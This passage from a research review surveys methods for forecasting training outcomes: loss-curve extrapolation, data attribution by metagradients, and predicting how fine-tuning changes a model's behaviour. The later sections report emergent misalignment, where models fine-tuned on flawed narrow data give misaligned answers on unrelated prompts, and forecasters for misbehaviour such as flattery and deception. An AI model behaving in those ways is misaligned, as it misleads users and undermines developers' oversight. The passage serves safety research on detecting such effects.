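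Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models in 36 pairs. In one model of each pair, they froze part of the network after the first 20% of training, so the early loss curve that the forecasters saw could not show the change. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both identified the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and it rose by 0.116. Because every pair tested the same change, this is weaker evidence than the 36 successes might suggest, but it shows that a forecaster can use knowledge of training and not just the shape of a curve.

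Such forecasts can save computation. In ten pretraining sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run per sweep to continue. On average, the chosen run's final loss was above the best one by less than 1% of the sweep's range. Choosing runs by forecast took 34% to 43% less training than it would have taken to match this result by continuing the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark. The forecasts produced no such saving in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

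*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts how well a model will perform after fine-tuning from statistics of the dataset and a short trial run. Over more than 1,300 runs of one language model, its predictions were better than those made by stopping training early and extrapolating.

### Predicting the effect of removing data

Data attribution forecasts how a model's outputs would change if some training examples had been missing. The obvious method is to retrain without them. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead calculates how sensitive the output is to each example's weight in the training loss, then adds up the sensitivities for the removed examples.

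We can illustrate this by training the one-weight network $f_w(x)=wx$ from $w=0$ with learning rate 0.1 on three examples in turn: A is $(x,y)=(1,1)$, B is $(2,1)$ and C is $(1,3)$. We want to forecast the trained network's output for $x=1$, which equals the final weight.

1. Run the training and record every change. A raises the weight by 0.1, B by 0.16 and C by 0.274, so the final weight is 0.534.
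2. Work backwards to find how much of each change survives the later steps. A step on input $x$ multiplies any earlier difference in the weight by $1-0.1x^2$, which is 0.9 for C and 0.6 for B.
3. Multiply each change by the fraction that survives.

| Example | Change when used | Fraction that survives | Influence on the final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | $0.6\times0.9=0.54$ | 0.054 |
| B | 0.160 | 0.9 | 0.144 |
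| C | 0.274 | 1 | 0.274 |

Without A, the forecast is $0.534-0.054=0.480$, and retraining on B and C gives exactly 0.480. If we remove both A and B, the forecast is $0.534-0.198=0.336$, but retraining gives 0.300. The method treats the influences as independent, although the size of C's update depends on the earlier updates from A and B.

In a large network, the backward calculation has to go through the entire training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made this feasible for models with up to two billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom then removed random sets of 1% of the training data and compared the forecast losses with the results of retraining. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. It was 0.97 for instruction tuning of the language model Gemma-2B, where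 earlier methods did no better than chance. The forecasts became less accurate as they removed more data.

The backward calculation behind these forecasts takes three to five times as much compute as training and covers only one output. After that, forecasting the effect of any removal on that output takes a single sum. Retraining takes less compute for one removal, but the backward calculation takes less in total after about five.

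The cost rises with the number of outputs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce it by measuring combinations of outputs in one backward pass and estimating the individual influences from the results. For 500 outputs and 1% of the data removed, the average correlations were:

| Backward passes | Image classifier | Small language model |
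|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (one per output) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A tenfold saving therefore loses most of the accuracy. The cheaper versions also need an extra forward calculation for each backward pass.

Adding up the influences of individual examples can give a badly wrong forecast when the removed examples resemble each other. Suppose ten examples state the same fact and any one of them is enough to teach it. Removing one changes nothing, so each has an influence near zero, and so does the sum. But a model trained without all ten would not know the fact. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, raises this objection to methods that assume additive influences, and proposes a method that also estimates how examples interact.

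Gunn proves that his forecasts can be as accurate as one likes if training is stable, which roughly means that interactions among more and more examples quickly become negligible. The preparation costs on the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

training runs, where $\varepsilon$ is the error and $\delta$ the chance of failure. For an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 460 runs before constants and smaller factors. Each later forecast costs a similar multiple of running the finished model, and the question doesn't have to be known in advance. So far, Gunn has checked the stability assumption only in minimal experiments on a tiny language model.

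All these methods work only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Emulating networks generally don't respond this way, so the high correlations are good evidence that the tested runs did not behave like the worst cases. But Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures are not smooth enough, and that finding a smooth variant can take work. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and apply attribution only to the steps that follow.

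### Predicting how fine-tuning will change behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can also change its behavior on other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models fine-tuned on flawed medical, financial and sports data. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, the models gave misaligned answers in 27%, 35% and 27% of samples, respectively. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and developers usually discover it by testing the finished model.

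*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to forecast such changes before fine-tuning. Its method averages the model's internal representations of the new data and adds the result to the model's calculations as it answers test questions. In four comparisons, this took 10% to 27% of the GPU time needed for fine-tuning. In one task, the method gave a useful warning but badly underestimated the effect. It forecast that an unintended behaviour would appear 23% of the time, but after fine-tuning the behaviour appeared 63% of the time. Searches of the data for keywords or related meanings had forecast 0%.

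*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares a forecast from the starting weights with the changes that fine-tuning produces across many test items. In one group of runs, the correlation was about 0.8 after 20 steps and stayed there through step 375. So the starting model largely determines which items will shift. But the correlation does not show which dataset will cause the shift, which a developer choosing between datasets needs to know.

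The broadest test of that second question comes from Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They ask whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase one of 16 known kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception. Their forecaster combines four numbers:

- how often this misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data push the model towards it, as judged by a language model
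- how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model already misbehaves in this way

The test used new datasets and five models more capable than any the researchers had used to fit the forecaster. Given one case where the misbehaviour increased and one where it did not, the forecaster ranked them correctly 80% of the time. Leading language models that read examples and gave a probability scored between 48% and 65%; guessing would score 50%.

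On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the forecaster was right about 70% of the time. That is better than chance, but a developer would still get many false alarms. Only about 22% of cases in the original test set were harmful. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both kinds of case, then out of every hundred cases it would flag about 15 of the 22 harmful ones and about 24 harmless ones.

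Chen, Lee and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and each of their datasets had about 1,000 examples. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, the resulting models often did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in longer, open-ended conversations.

Their forecaster also needs the misbehaviour to be specified in advance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a harder test, in which a language model is given only the dataset and has to predict the changes that training will cause, even on unrelated prompts. This is closer to the situation of a developer who does not yet know what might go wrong.

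### When is a forecast really cheaper?

Many of these forecasts look cheap only because someone has already paid for earlier training. The table separates the cost of preparing to forecast from the cost of each further answer:

| Forecast | Preparation | Each further answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel learning curve (Karkada and colleagues) | Statistics of the data; no training | A calculation, even for a different kernel |
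| Loss of a larger model | A series of completed smaller runs | A calculation |
| Rest of a loss curve (Zhao and colleagues) | A trained language model | The first 20% of the new run |
| Removing data (Ilyas and Engstrom) | The completed run, plus 3–5 times its cost per output | A sum |
| Removing data (Gunn) | Hundreds of times the cost of the run | Hundreds of evaluations of the model |
| Effect of fine-tuning (Wang and colleagues) | A trained base model | 10–27% of the fine-tuning time |
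| Effect of fine-tuning (Chen, Lee and colleagues) | A trained base model and fine-tuning runs on other models | Reading the dataset and testing the base model |

Only the kernel forecast avoids training altogether. Among the methods developers use in practice, scaling laws come closest to this, because the small runs can take far less compute than the large one. The two methods for removing data spread the compute for a run over many questions about it. The fine-tuning forecasts save part of fine-tuning, which usually takes little compute compared with the pretraining it depends on.

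Spreading the training compute over many forecasts is still useful. Chen, Lee and colleagues' forecaster improved little after about 1,000 training cases. If each fine-tuned model supplies one case for each of the 16 kinds of misbehaviour, about 60 fine-tuning runs would provide about 1,000 cases, and the same forecaster could then screen thousands of datasets. But it would not help with the first model of a new kind unless what it had learned from earlier models still applied.

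### Why good averages leave behaviour open

Researchers can sometimes forecast the results of training with less computation than the training itself would take. Ordinary loss curves are smooth enough to extrapolate, and in the tested cases small changes to the data had nearly additive effects. Researchers mostly found these regularities by measurement and then extrapolated from them. In kernel regression, they can use theory to calculate how quickly the error falls, given the data and the target. No theory can do this yet for large language models, so developers still have to measure the exponent of the scaling law.

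Averages are easier to forecast partly because training is random. If $f$ is the result of a run and $\hat f$ is the forecast, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E f\big)^2+\mathbb E\big[(f-\mathbb E f)^2\big].$$

A better forecast can reduce the first part, but the second comes from the random seed, so no forecaster can reduce it without using the seed. Suppose a classifier gets a borderline image right for half of all seeds. Without the seed, nobody can predict its answer better than a coin flip. But on 10,000 such images, if its errors are independent, its accuracy will almost always be between 49% and 51%.

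Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast when they forecast the progress of AI agents doing research tasks. For a single agent's run, no method did better than using the best score so far as the forecast. For the median of several runs on the same task, the best language models had a skill of about 0.34, and they were fairly good at ranking tasks by how much improvement was still to come.

Fixing the random seed does not remove every obstacle to forecasting. With the seed fixed, data attribution forecasts individual outputs very well, but it only predicts the effects of small changes to a completed run. A developer who wants to know how a new dataset will affect a model's behaviour has no such run.

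Emergent misalignment shows why an accurate forecast of the loss would not help much. Two models can fit the same flawed medical data equally well, yet one may give bad advice only about medicine while the other misbehaves on many subjects. The difference appears only on prompts about other subjects, where it can affect more than a quarter of the answers, so it is easy to measure once someone thinks to test for it. A forecast made before training has to identify which model the data will produce, but the best current methods can only estimate the odds of kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already listed.
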